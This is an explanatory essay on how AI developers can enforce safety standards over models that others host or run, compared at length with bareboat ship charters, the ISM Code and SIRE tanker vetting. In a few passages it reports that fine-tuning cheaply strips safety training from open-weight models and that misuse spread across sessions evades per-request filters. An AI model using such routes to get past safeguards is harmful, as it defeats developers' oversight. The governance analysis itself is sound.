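# How a developer can maintain its safety standards over systems that others operate

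## What does it mean to keep safety standards over a system that someone else runs?

A company that builds or owns a powerful system often lets others run it. A shipowner leases out a ship, a chemical maker sells to factories, and an AI developer sells access to its model to firms that build products on it. The company may still want the operator to meet its safety requirements. How far it can enforce them depends on what it still controls, how much of the operator's conduct it can observe, and what the operator stands to lose by ignoring them.

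A developer might train a language model that ends up in a hospital. A cloud provider hosts the model, running it on the provider's computers and using it to answer requests sent over the internet. The provider is an intermediary because it passes access to the model on to others. A software firm builds a product on the model, such as a tool that drafts discharge letters from patient records. The firm is the operator, the party that runs the system day to day, and the hospital that buys the tool is the end user. The patient receives the letter but has no part in producing it.

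The developer holds the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and knows the results of its own safety tests. It also writes the instructions that rank highest. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes these as the top of a "prompt stack", in which the developer's baseline rules constrain the operator's instructions, and both constrain what the end user can ask for. But the developer doesn't know when a ward in a particular hospital has started sending the letters out unread.

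The cloud provider controls the machines and can cut a customer off. It can inspect traffic as its terms permit, but it may not know what the tool is for. The software firm writes the tool's standing instructions, decides which records the model can draw on, and adds its own filters. It can see its own logs but not the model's inner workings. The hospital decides who uses the tool and whether a doctor checks each letter. Its staff will probably be the first to notice errors, but they usually can't see the instructions that led to them.

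In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) state as a general rule that an actor in such a chain sees and controls only the components it manages. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude that "no single actor in the chain has a complete picture", and they give reasons why knowledge of risks doesn't reach others in the chain. Firms withhold it as commercially confidential. Sometimes the party that created a risk hasn't noticed it. And some risks arise only when one firm's component is combined with another's, so there was nothing to pass on beforehand.

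Real supply chains are more complicated than the hospital example. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that one organisation often fills several roles at once; OpenAI is a research lab, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. The software firm might also train the model further on medical text, which would make it a modifier as well as an operator. It could do this without holding the weights. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies the base model and the computers for the extra training, while the customer supplies data and expertise.

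### Four degrees of possession

Shipowners have long hired out ships under either a time charter, in which the owner still runs the ship, or a bareboat charter, in which the charterer takes full possession. Developers provide AI models under a similar range of arrangements.

| Who holds the model | Can the developer observe use? | Can it update the system? | Can it switch the system off? |
|---|---|---|---|
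| The developer hosts it | Yes, within its privacy terms | Yes | Yes, for one customer or for all |
| An intermediary hosts it | Only what the intermediary shares | By delivering a new version | Only through the intermediary |
| The customer runs it on its own machines | Only what the customer reports | Only if the customer installs the update | No, unless the customer accepted a built-in cut-off |
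| Anyone can download the weights | No | It can publish a new version, but old copies stay in use | No |

A developer that hosts its own model is in the strongest position to maintain its safety standards, since every request passes through its computers. It can also quickly change the model for everyone. But *AI Supply Chains* (2025) warns that a flaw in one model update can spread to the many products built on it.

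The company that bills customers for a model does not always run it. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes Claude models that customers buy through Microsoft but that Anthropic, their developer, operates on either Microsoft's infrastructure or its own. Anthropic's safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review, and older models retire on Anthropic's schedule, so for the developer this arrangement is close to selling directly to customers.

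Even a host may have a limited view of how the system is used, because many business customers insist that nobody store their data. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but catching misuse that is spread over many sessions and accounts requires a stored record, because each piece looks harmless alone. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse follows this pattern.

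Amazon Web Services (AWS) is an intermediary that hosts models from many developers on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer has no access to logs, prompts or answers. The developer can still set conditions on the use of its models. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers can use three of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, only if they let AWS keep their prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days and let AWS staff review them. Anthropic requires this human review, but AWS carries it out and Anthropic never receives the content. A customer that has set its account to store nothing gets an error when it calls one of these models, unless it has an exemption. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also looks for breaches of its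 own terms and the developers' terms, and may suspend a customer that breaks them or ignores AWS's questions.

When Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts with Anthropic. Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* objected that customers in regulated industries had chosen Bedrock so that model developers would never see their data. AWS no longer shares the prompts with Anthropic. This change suggests that the parties negotiate how much a developer can observe through an intermediary, and that the technology only partly determines it.

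A developer can see very little of what its models do once the customer controls the machines. Anthropic told a US appeals court in April 2026 that it had no visibility into its models, no technical control over them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). This was true even though some of the computers were outside military premises. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reports that Anthropic could supply updates only with the approval of the government and its cloud provider, so its access depended on who controlled the environment. Anthropic had a motive to stress its lack of control, because it was answering the charge that it might interfere with military systems. But the opposing party knew how the network worked, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented its account.

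The developer still has some influence over the model's behavior through its training. A model that Anthropic has trained to decline certain tasks will tend to decline them on anyone's machines. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the appeals court later treated that training as a way of "manipulating" the product.

Even trained-in limits are fragile in open-weight models, which anyone may download. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research in which modifiers undid a model's safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities. It also notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly held over 900,000 of them, many apparently modified from earlier ones. No developer could track every version of its model among so many. The licence still binds the people who accept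 it, but the developer must find a breach and then sue.

### The levers

A developer can try to hold operators to its standards in six ways. It can choose its customers, as Anthropic does in limiting its Claude Mythos models to approved partners, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. It can write contract terms, above all a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model; Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 distinct restrictions across the policies of 30 developers. It can build limits into the system by training the model to refuse some requests or by filtering inputs and outputs. It can monitor use as it happens, or audit the operator's conduct or records against a stated standard. It can train the operator's staff. And it can withdraw the system by suspending an account or refusing to renew a contract or supply the next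 version. A handover weakens some of these methods more than others. Built-in limits stay with the weights until somebody removes them, whereas live monitoring and suspension need a continuing connection that the developer, or an intermediary acting for it, can use.

### When does an operator comply?

Suppose the developer's terms require that a clinician check every draft letter before the tool files it. The software firm has to build the checking step, pay people to maintain it, and sell a slower product. If it quietly lets hospitals skip the check, the developer probably won't know. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party's conduct affects another who can't fully observe it, and the first party bears the burden of behaving well. Much of the harm from a wrong letter falls on the patient, and some falls on the developer's reputation.

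The operator knows more than the developer only about how the system is used. Reed and colleagues observe that developers know of limitations and failure modes in their models that users may not. Moral hazard describes only the part of the problem in which the operator knows enough to comply but would rather not.

For that half a simple condition goes a long way. Let c be what compliance costs the operator, p the chance that the developer catches a breach and cuts the operator off, and L what the operator then loses, all over the same period. An operator that breaks the rule saves c for certain and expects to lose p × L. If it cares only about money, it complies when

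c < p × L, or equivalently p > c / L.

In a hypothetical version of the hospital example, compliance costs the software firm $200,000, and losing the model would cost it $2 million in cancelled contracts and rebuilding the product on something else. Complying is then worth the cost to the firm only if p exceeds 10%. If a rival developer releases a model that works nearly as well, and the firm could switch to it for $500,000, p has to exceed 40%, even though the clinician check costs the same and the developer monitors the firm just as closely.

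Competition between developers weakens each one's influence over its operators because they can switch to another model, but that influence is stronger when switching is expensive. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application built around one model's quirks may be costly to "transplant" to another. The paper reasonably treats this as a concern about market concentration, but the same lock-in also strengthens a developer's threat to withdraw access.

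The probability p is the chance that the developer catches a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts on it. If the developer would detect the missing check 30% of the time, and would cut the firm off in half of those cases, p is 15%. When L is $2 million, the expected loss is $300,000, so the firm complies. With the rival on the market, the expected loss is $75,000, and the firm doesn't comply. Strictly, the firm's decision depends on its own guess at p. Klyman found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their usage policies, so operators have to guess, and one that has never heard of anyone losing access may well guess low.

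The developer can also lower c. If it supplies a ready-made checking tool that reduces the firm's cost to $50,000, the 15% chance is enough again, even with the rival on the market. Something similar seems to be happening with data storage. Anthropic reports that customers found its 30-day retention rule hard to accept, partly because adding another company that holds their data meant notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. In response, Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Automated systems scan the data and send warnings straight to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to review it. This should lower the cost of following the rule, but it also leaves the follow-up to the customer being monitored.

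Who holds the model affects both the chance that a violation is detected (p) and what the operator loses if it is (L). A developer that hosts the model can raise p by monitoring more closely, and can suspend access immediately. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, p depends on what audits find, and L is smaller because the operator loses only future versions and support. With downloaded weights, the developer has no access to withdraw, so L is only what a court might award.

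The condition leaves out a lot, including honest mistakes. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot in which an employee types that they are feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a passing bad mood. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, so raising p would not prevent it. Williams and colleagues cite a finding that further training on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards without the modifier intending it. People outside the operator can also misuse a system. Anthropic says that some of the abuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials.

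An operator may also fail through incompetence, when it knows the rule and wants to follow it but lacks the people to do so. Reed and colleagues remark that the firms adapting models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. If a developer threatens such a firm, it will mostly get promises. Training the firm's staff, or not selling to it yet, would do more to maintain the standards.

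Reputation mostly pushes towards compliance. If hospitals would stop buying from a firm that had lost its model over a safety breach, L is much larger than the cost of switching, and a firm that sells itself on safety may comply even when p is close to zero. But the developer would also lose revenue by cutting off a big customer, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that large enterprise users can have considerable influence over the companies that supply them. An operator of that size may reasonably doubt that the developer would carry out the threat.

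## How do shipowners keep standards over ships that others operate?

A charter is a contract to hire a ship, and owners use voyage, time and bareboat charters. Gilabert Gascón's *Insurance related problems in bareboat charter agreements* distinguishes them by who has the nautical management (the crew and the safe running of the ship) and who has the commercial management (the work the ship does). Under a voyage charter, the customer pays the owner to carry a cargo from one port to another, and the owner keeps both kinds of management. Under a time charter, the owner keeps only the nautical management. Under a bareboat charter, the charterer takes over both, along with possession of the ship.

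| | Voyage charter | Time charter | Bareboat charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the crew? | Owner | Owner | Charterer |
| Who maintains the ship? | Owner | Owner | Charterer |
| Who insures the ship? | Owner | Owner | Usually the charterer |
| Who gives the trading orders? | Owner, within the agreed voyage | Charterer, within agreed limits | Charterer, within agreed limits |
| Who holds the safety management certificates? | Owner or its manager | Owner or its manager | Charterer or its manager |

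Under *NYPE 2015*, a standard form for time charters, the owner supplies the master and crew, pays their wages and the insurance, and keeps the ship "in a thoroughly efficient state". i-law's *Time Charters* (2014) describes much the same duties in the older New York Produce form. An owner that hires out a ship on these terms maintains its safety standards by running the ship itself. An owner that charters out a ship bareboat, meaning without a crew, has to rely on its contract, inspections and the rules that governments impose on whoever runs the ship.

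### BARECON 2017, from delivery to repossession

No uniform international law governs bareboat charters, so most parties start from a standard form. The best known is BARECON, which the shipping association BIMCO drafts and which dates from 1974. The latest edition is BARECON 2017, according to BIMCO's *Explanatory Notes*. According to *BARECON 2017* (2017), a briefing by the law firm Watson Farley & Williams, parties often add their own clauses, so a real charter may give the owner more or less than the standard text does.

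The owner must deliver the ship "in a seaworthy condition and in every respect ready for service". Earlier editions required only "due diligence", or reasonable care. Watson Farley & Williams call the new duty absolute, meaning that if a surveyor finds a crack in the hull just before the handover, the owner is in breach however careful it has been. Once the charterer accepts the ship, it can no longer complain about the ship's condition unless a hidden defect that existed at delivery comes to light within twelve months or another agreed period. The owner then pays for the repair but not for the lost time.

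The ship must also be "in class" at delivery, which means that it meets the rules of a classification society, a private body that publishes technical rules for hulls and machinery and surveys ships against them. Its class certificates must be valid for at least six more months, unless the parties agree otherwise, and it must have no outstanding repairs required by the society. Each side appoints a surveyor to record the ship's condition, which gives them a baseline for any later dispute over who let it deteriorate.

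Before delivery, the charterer may put up to two representatives on board to get to know the ship. They are there "in the capacity of observers only" and may not interfere with its operation. The owner has the same right before the charterer returns the ship. This is the owner's best chance to watch the charterer's crew at work for days at a time, but it comes when the charter is nearly over.

From delivery on, the ship is under the charterer's "complete control in every respect". The charterer must keep it in good repair, follow "good commercial maintenance practice" and maintain its class, all at its own expense. It must dry-dock the ship at least every sixty months, or as often as the classification society or the flag state (the country where the ship is registered) requires. It must also tell the owner about the ship's intended employment, planned dry-docking and major repairs. The owner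 doesn't have to write its own technical standard, because the classification society has already written one and keeps it up to date.

New rules can be expensive, however. If the law or the society requires new equipment during the charter, the default is that the charterer pays for all of it. CMS, another law firm, considers this suitable mainly when the charterer is taking the ship for its whole life. A charterer with two years left has good reason to put off buying equipment that will mostly benefit the owner. The parties can instead agree to share any cost above a set amount. If the equipment will last as long as the ship, then

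charterer's share = cost × (years left on the charter ÷ years of life left in the ship).

Suppose the equipment costs $2 million, the ship has ten years of life left, and the charter has two years left. The charterer pays $400,000 instead of the full $2 million. If the equipment will wear out before the ship does, the formula uses the equipment's expected life rather than the ship's. Sharing the cost this way makes the charterer more likely to comply.

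The owner may inspect the ship or send a surveyor at any time after reasonable notice, provided that this doesn't unduly disrupt the ship's trading. The owner pays the surveyor's fee, and the charterer keeps paying hire for any time lost. The owner may also ask for documents, and CMS notes that the 2017 edition widened this right from log books to certificates and class, maintenance and other records. The wider right is useful because the charterer can email maintenance records while the ship is at sea, whereas a surveyor has to wait for it to reach port.

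The charterer needs the owner's written approval for structural or substantial changes, and the owner can require the charterer to reverse them before returning the ship. A surveyor would probably spot a new cargo hatch. Changes to an AI model are harder for its developer to spot, because further training can weaken the model's refusals without leaving an obvious sign in the weights. The charterer also needs the owner's consent to pass the ship to another bareboat charterer. If the ship is mortgaged, the parties can agree that the charterer will also follow the lender's instructions on operation, insurance and repairs.

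By default the charterer buys insurance against damage to the ship, war risks and claims by third parties, on terms that the owner approves. For a short charter the owner may prefer to buy the insurance instead. In either case the charterer may not use the ship in a way that breaks the terms of the policy unless the insurer agrees.

Insurance can also reduce the charterer's loss. In the *Ocean Victory* case of 2017, the UK Supreme Court held that, under the 1989 form, an insurer that had paid for damage to a jointly insured ship could not recover the money from the charterer. BIMCO then rewrote the clause so that an insurance payment would not end the charterer's liability. Gilabert Gascón concludes that the change will make little practical difference when the charterer at fault is itself insured under the policy. If that's right, liability for damage to the ship gives a charterer less reason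 to be careful than one would expect from reading the contract.

The main defaults that allow the owner to terminate carry different amounts of warning:

| Charterer's default | Time to put it right |
|---|---|
| It fails to pay hire | Three banking days after written notice |
| It breaks the trading restrictions | None stated |
| It fails to keep the ship insured, where that is its duty | None stated |
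| It neglects maintenance or loses class | "As soon as practically possible" after notice, and before the insurance suffers |

The owner has no express right to terminate the charter if the charterer refuses an inspection or makes unapproved changes. It could claim damages, or argue under general contract law that the breach was serious enough to end the charter. Careless seamanship isn't an express ground for termination either, but the owner may be able to terminate for it under the trading restrictions. These forbid anything that might breach the laws of the flag state or of the places where the ship trades, and those laws include rules on safe management.

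*Bareboat Charters* (i-law, 2025) reproduces a clause that lets an owner who has terminated the charter repossess the ship at its "current or next port of call" or at a port convenient to the owner. Until then, the charterer holds the ship as a "gratuitous bailee", someone who looks after another's property without payment. Repossession takes effect when the owner's representative steps on board, and the charterer has to pay off the crew and send them home. The owner can repossess a ship this way because a ship, unlike a model's weights, is a single object that has to stop for fuel and cargo.

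### The ISM Code

BARECON deals much more with the condition of the ship than with the people who run it. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code deals with those people. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the Code in November 1993, according to *MSIS 2 International Management Code for the Safe Operation of Ships*, the UK government's instructions to its surveyors. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and national law make the Code binding. For example, Australia's maritime safety authority attached the full text to one of its marine orders (AMSA, 2011).

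The Code puts its duties on the "Company". Deutsche Flagge's *ISM Code*, the German flag authority's copy, defines this as the owner or any other organisation, "such as the Manager, or the bareboat Charterer", that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take on all the Code's duties. When a bareboat charter begins, the duties therefore pass to the charterer, or to a professional manager that it hires. The owner must tell the flag state who has taken over, but doesn't have to run a safety system of its own.

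The Company must write and follow a safety management system, which sets out how its staff carry out risky work, maintain equipment, report accidents and respond to emergencies. The flag state, or often a classification society acting for it, audits the system and issues two kinds of certificate. The Company receives a Document of Compliance, which covers its organisation ashore, and each ship receives a Safety Management Certificate, which covers how the crew apply the system on board. Both last up to five years. Auditors check the Company every year and each ship at least once between renewals.

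The Company must also carry out internal audits on board and ashore at least once a year. Where the Company's size allows, the auditors must come from outside the area they are auditing. It must also name a "designated person ashore", who monitors the safety of each ship and has direct access to top management. A master whose commercial manager keeps refusing to pay for a repair can go to this person instead.

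The certificates can make a breach very expensive. If the flag state withdraws a Company's Document of Compliance, the Company also loses the Safety Management Certificates that depend on it. A charterer that runs twenty ships under one document could lose the right to trade with all twenty if auditors trace serious failings to its head office, a larger loss than any single owner could threaten.

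But the owner isn't part of this system. The designated person works for the charterer, and the external auditors report to the charterer and the flag state. An owner could argue that its right to see "other records" under BARECON includes the audit reports. At the end of the charter, the owner receives the ship's plans and maintenance records, but BARECON expressly excludes the charterer's ISM manuals, which contain the instructions the crew worked under.

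### A ship loses its class in mid-ocean

Suppose an owner has chartered out a bulk carrier on the standard BARECON terms. With two years of the charter left, an employee of the owner checks the classification society's website and finds that the society has suspended the ship's class because the charterer missed a survey. The ship is loaded and twelve days from its next port.

On the first day the owner can ask for the class and maintenance records, which the charterer must let it inspect "whenever requested". It can also ask the insurer whether the ship is still covered. Under standard English hull-insurance terms, cover ends automatically when class lapses, but a ship at sea stays covered until the next port, so the owner may have twelve days before its ship is uninsured.

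The owner should also send written notice the same day, because the charterer's time to put things right starts only then. The charter sets no number of days, only "as soon as practically possible". That probably means at the next suitable port, since the classification society's surveyor will almost certainly need to board the ship. An overdue annual survey might then take a day or two, but if the ship has to go into dry dock, finding a berth and doing the work could take weeks.

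While the ship is at sea, the owner can do very little to it. The owner can't get a surveyor on board. It can urge the charterer to divert to a nearer port, but it can't order the master to turn, because the crew are the charterer's servants "for all purposes whatsoever", even if the owner originally appointed them. Even if the owner were already entitled to terminate the charter and gave notice, the crew would go on sailing the ship for a company that no longer had a charter.

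When the ship arrives, the owner's surveyor can go aboard. If the charterer has booked the survey and the classification society restores the ship's class, the charter continues. The owner may be able to claim any loss it can prove, but the standard form doesn't let the owner impose a fine, demand a new master or take over the maintenance for six months.

If the charterer has booked nothing, the owner has to decide when it has waited long enough. Should it terminate too early, arbitrators may later find that it had no right to, and award the charterer damages for the two lost years. The insurance gives it firmer ground. If cover has ended and it was the charterer's job to keep the ship insured, the owner can terminate without allowing any time for a remedy. It might also argue that sailing out of class breaks the flag state's law and therefore the trading restrictions. The charterer would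 reply that the parties agreed a specific procedure for lost class and that the owner is trying to get round it. I

 would expect a cautious owner to rely on the insurance.

With a cooperative charterer, repossession could take a day. Under the clause, the owner may retake the ship "without hindrance or interference by the Charterers, courts or local authorities", but a contract between two companies can't bind a court. If the master refuses to hand over the ship, the owner will need an order from a court at the port, which could take days or much longer. A final ruling will take longer still, because disputes go by default to three arbitrators in London, and the other side has fourteen days just to name its arbitrator. Meanwhile, the cargo belongs to other people, who will want it delivered.

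The owner's representative is then in charge of a ship that still has no class and no crew. Before the ship can sail, the owner must find a crew, get the survey done and appoint a Company with a suitable Document of Compliance. That Company can obtain an interim Safety Management Certificate, which lasts up to six months. An owner that doesn't operate ships would be wise to line up a manager before sending the termination notice.

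On a time charter, the lapse would have been the owner's own failure, because the owner keeps the ship in class. The charterer's orders are the more likely danger. If the charterer tells the ship to sail through a severe storm to save two days, the master, who works for the owner, may refuse. Under SOLAS, neither the owner nor the charterer may stop a master from taking a decision that is necessary for safety. But the refusal needs a real safety reason. In *The Hill Harmony*, a case reported in 2001, a master had taken a longer route across the Pacific for fear of bad weather. The House of Lords held the owner in breach because the arbitrators had found no good reason for ignoring the charterer's choice of route.

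A master on a bareboat charter has the same legal protection, but he works for the company that gave the order. A time charter is also easier to end, because the owner can withdraw the ship by telling its own master to stop taking the charterer's orders. Watson Farley & Williams explain that BARECON 2017 replaced "withdraw" with "terminate" because a bareboat owner isn't providing a service to withdraw. A developer that hosts its own model is in much the same position as the time-charter owner.

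### What the owner can't see or judge

Inspections reveal the condition of a ship much better than the conduct of its crew. Corrosion remains between visits, and a surveyor can measure it. A crew that skips safety drills or falsifies its records of rest hours can behave well while a visitor is on board, and reasonable notice of an inspection gives it time to prepare. A surveyor who spends two days a year on a ship sees about 0.5% of its working time. ISM audits do examine conduct, but they are also occasional and depend heavily on records that the crew writes.

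Even when the owner knows about a breach, its final remedy is to terminate the whole charter. Suppose the charterer pays $15,000 a day, a new one would pay only $11,000, and 600 days remain. Terminating would cost the owner $2.4 million in lost hire, plus the expense of recovering the ship. The owner could claim this from the charterer, but a charterer that has stopped maintaining its ship may have no money. The owner will probably tolerate a lot of poor maintenance before terminating. If a new charterer would pay $20,000 a day, the owner might terminate over a much smaller fault. How strictly an owner enforces its standards may therefore depend on the price of hiring ships as well as on the danger.

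Some owners have never run a ship. In a sale and leaseback, an operator sells its ships to a financier and immediately hires them back. In October 2019 Navios Maritime Acquisition Corporation (2019), a tanker company, agreed a $90.8 million sale and leaseback with a Chinese bank's leasing company to finance six tankers. In a sample of the contracts Navios filed, subsidiaries of the leasing company became the owners and Navios's own subsidiaries became the bareboat charterers. Navios had owned the ships, so it knew them far better than the new owner did.

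A financier mainly needs to receive the hire and for the ship to keep its value. It can pay a surveyor to inspect the ship, but it may not know when to do so or how worried to be by the report. Most AI developers have the opposite problem, since they know the system better than its surroundings. A financier can make up for some of its inexperience by relying on the classification society, the flag state, the insurer and, for tankers, the oil companies that inspect ships before hiring them.

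## How do oil companies vet ships they neither own nor run?

When an oil company hires a tanker for a voyage, someone else owns the ship and employs the crew. The oil company can't replace the master or order a repair, but it can refuse to hire the ship. Customers vet a ship by checking its condition and management before they decide whether to use it. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* (Grbić, Čulin and Perković, 2018) explains that oil and chemical companies began vetting to limit their liability and protect their reputations. Careless vetting can itself create liability, as it did for Total after the tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in 1999.

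Oil companies share inspection reports so that a busy tanker doesn't have to answer much the same questions for each company's inspector. The Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), an association formed in 1970, launched the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) for this purpose in 1993. OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0* web page lists over 22,500 reports on more than 8,000 vessels in twelve months, and more than 8,000 downloads a month. That works out at about four downloads per report. Members pay £47 for a report and most other buyers pay £58, which is far cheaper than sending an inspector to a foreign port.

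### From request to report

Under the programme's rules (OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0*, 2023), the ship's operator must request the inspection and nominate one or more oil companies to carry it out. If the first declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, the request passes to the next. An oil company that wants to inspect a particular ship must tell the operator to send it a request. The operator and the oil company settle who pays, and OCIMF stays out of it because of competition law.

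The oil company then assigns an inspector, usually a former senior deck or engineer officer. Oil companies nominate and train inspectors, and OCIMF accredits them for particular types of ship and employs assessors to check their work. A company should not assign an inspector who has a known conflict of interest with the ship or its operator. It should also avoid one who carried out the ship's last inspection, or whose inspections over the past year were more than a quarter on the same operator's ships. These limits are important because the operator can choose which oil companies to approach, and experiments in other industries have found that auditors are lenient with firms that choose and pay them.

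Before the visit, the operator uploads the ship's certificates, a standard set of photographs and answers about its recent history. Software uses the operator's answers to compile a question set for that ship, drawing on four kinds of question:

| Kind of question | When the inspector has to answer it |
|---|---|
| Core | At every inspection where it applies, because it concerns a significant risk |
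| Rotational | Occasionally, in a pattern that the operator can't predict |
| Conditional | When the operator's answers call for a check, for example on an audit it says it has carried out |
| Campaign | At every inspection for a fixed period, after an incident or in response to a trend |

A crew can rehearse the core questions, but it has to be ready for any of the rotational ones. The software doesn't use earlier results to select questions, so a ship with a poor record doesn't get a harder set. But the inspector sees any faults that the previous inspector recorded under the core questions.

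The visit takes about eight hours. At the end, the inspector goes through the faults (OCIMF calls them "negative observations") with the master, who can offer further evidence. The inspector submits the report within 72 hours, and the oil company checks it for errors but can't edit it. The ship's operator then has fourteen days to add comments before OCIMF's system publishes the report automatically.

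An operator can't have a report withdrawn because it dislikes the result. If the master stops an inspection partway through, the inspector must still submit the answers completed so far. OCIMF can withdraw a "covering inspection", such as one that follows a bad report too quickly for the operator to have fixed the problems.

The report is available for twelve months to OCIMF members, terminals, port authorities and companies that regularly charter tankers. Government safety bodies can read it for free. A financier that owns a tanker but has never run one isn't on the list, and the operator may use its own reports only internally, so the owner with the most to learn from an inspection may be unable to read the report.

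The inspection doesn't give a ship a pass or fail. Each company that reads the report weighs the observations against its own criteria, alongside other evidence such as government inspections, accident records and feedback from terminals. One company might accept a tanker with a worn mooring winch for a sheltered port, while another refuses it for an exposed one. Competition law is probably another reason each company decides for itself, because a joint verdict by rival oil companies could look like a boycott. OCIMF has filed the programme's guidelines with the European Commission and the US Federal Trade Commission.

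### Watching the crew work

Since September 2024, operators have been able to request only the current version, SIRE 2.0, according to OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 now live* (2024). In its first year, 460 accredited inspectors completed over 22,000 inspections, according to Marine Link's *OCIMF Celebrates First Anniversary of Ship Inspection Report Program* (2025). This version introduced the tailored question sets and the tablets on which inspectors record their answers. The larger change is the attention inspectors pay to how the crew performs its tasks.

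An inspector can now record separate findings about equipment, procedures and people under a single question. Navguide Solutions' *Intertanko SIRE 2.0 Guide* reproduces a question about certificates, for example. The inspector has to find out whether the certificates are up to date, whether the classification society has imposed any conditions on the ship, and whether the master and senior officers know the company's procedure for keeping the certificates valid.

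Inspectors watch officers and crew at their normal work. For duties that may not come up during the visit, such as using lifesaving equipment, they interview people or ask for a demonstration. They note whether each person did better than expected, about as expected or worse, and choose from a fixed list of factors that may have affected the performance. An officer who fumbles a demonstration may not know the equipment, or may be nervous. OCIMF wants inspectors to report nervousness when it is evident.

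This partly makes up for how little a shipowner's inspections reveal about the crew. But the crew knows the inspector is coming, and a vessel in the database gets just under three inspections a year, according to OCIMF's figures. Inspectors can probably judge skill better than diligence in an eight-hour visit. They are likely to notice if an officer doesn't know how to launch a lifeboat, but an officer who knows how can demonstrate it perfectly even after skipping the monthly drills.

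OCIMF also monitors the inspectors. The tablet logs the time of each observation, the ship's position at the start and end of the visit, and the number of steps the inspector takes. A very low step count on a large tanker would suggest that the inspector did not tour the ship.

In OCIMF's 2024–25 user survey, 78% of inspectors said the question sets were appropriate for assessing safety, and 69% of operators said they covered the right scope. These answers show that users mostly accept the scheme, but not whether it has prevented any accidents.

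### The office ashore and the charter

A crew's habits depend heavily on the company that hires and trains it. OCIMF's companion scheme, Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA), covers that company's management ashore. The company rates its own practices in areas such as maintenance and navigation against OCIMF's four performance levels, and can share the results with oil companies.

In TMSA, the company that runs the ship assesses itself, which is an obvious weakness. SIRE 2.0 inspectors can check some of its claims on board. If the company declares that its superintendents have inspected the ship, the SIRE inspector has to read their reports. The same applies to specialist audits, which TMSA encourages but SIRE doesn't require. A company that reports one may improve its standing with oil companies, but it may also be asked whether the audit took place.

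Oil companies' opinions of a ship also affect contracts between other parties. Many charters contain vetting clauses, and an owner can lose money if its ship isn't approved, as Grbić and colleagues point out. Suppose a trader hires a tanker for two years to carry oil for several large companies. If those companies stop accepting the ship, the trader has to keep paying for a tanker it can't use. The trader might therefore ask the owner to promise that the ship will remain acceptable to four named companies, and to let the trader pay less or end the charter if it doesn't.

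Such a promise is hard to draft because no certificate of approval exists. The parties have to agree on what counts as acceptance, and on who bears the loss if an oil company changes its criteria while the ship stays the same. But the clause makes a refusal much more expensive for the owner, who could lose the rest of a two-year charter instead of a single voyage.

### Do inspections prevent accidents?

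The best-known estimate comes from Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*. They combined records of more than half a million ship arrivals with the insured values of hulls, cargoes and liabilities to third parties. Using statistical models of how long ships survive before they are lost, they estimated how far an inspection lowers the risk, and then converted the reduction into money:

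saving = reduction in the chance of loss × insured value.

For a ship insured for $100 million, a saving of $100,000 means the inspection lowered the chance of a total loss by 0.1 percentage points.

Knapp and colleagues estimated that a port state control inspection, which a government carries out on a foreign ship in one of its ports, saves $70,000 to $190,000 on average. The median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of ships must account for much of the benefit. Savings were larger for older and bigger ships. They also estimated that inspections by industry vetting schemes saved even more, especially for tankers.

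Other research measures faults instead of losses. *Targeting with combined risk dimensions* (2018) cites a finding by Cariou and colleagues that the number of faults on a ship tends to fall over repeated inspections. The ship may have become safer, or the crew may have learned what inspectors look for.

All such estimates may be biased because inspected ships are not a random sample. Governments pick ships that look risky, so a simple comparison could make inspections seem to cause accidents. Vetting probably has the opposite bias. An operator requests a SIRE inspection because it wants to work for oil companies, and an operator with a badly run ship may not bother. Vetted tankers would then have fewer accidents even if the inspections achieved nothing. Researchers can adjust for a ship's age, type and flag, but they can't easily measure how seriously its managers take maintenance. The larger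 estimated savings from industry inspections therefore deserve more caution than those from government inspections.

SIRE 2.0 may offer a cleaner test, although OCIMF didn't design it for that purpose. Operators can't predict which rotational questions the software will assign. A researcher could compare ships that happened to get a question about lifeboats with similar ships that didn't, and see which had more lifeboat faults a year later. This would measure the effect of asking the question, though not the effect of refusing to hire a bad ship.

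### Displacement and the shadow fleet

If oil companies refuse a ship, its owner can, instead of improving or scrapping it, offer it to a company that doesn't vet ships. The oil companies would then have fewer accidents with their own cargoes, but a coastal town would face the same risk from the ship when it carries another company's oil.

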